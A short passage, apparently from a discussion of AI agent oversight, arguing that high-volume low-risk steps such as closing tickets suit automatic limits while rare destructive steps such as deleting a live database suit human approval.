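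I think the choice between limits and human approval should depend on the step. For closing tickets, limits are clearly better. At 1,000 status changes a day and 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take more than eight hours, and the reviewer would almost never find anything wrong. Deleting a live database is potentially disastrous but rare, so asking a person first adds little work. If a supplier can't explain what an order sets off in its systems, and nothing limits the possible loss, the agent shouldn't place orders there yet.
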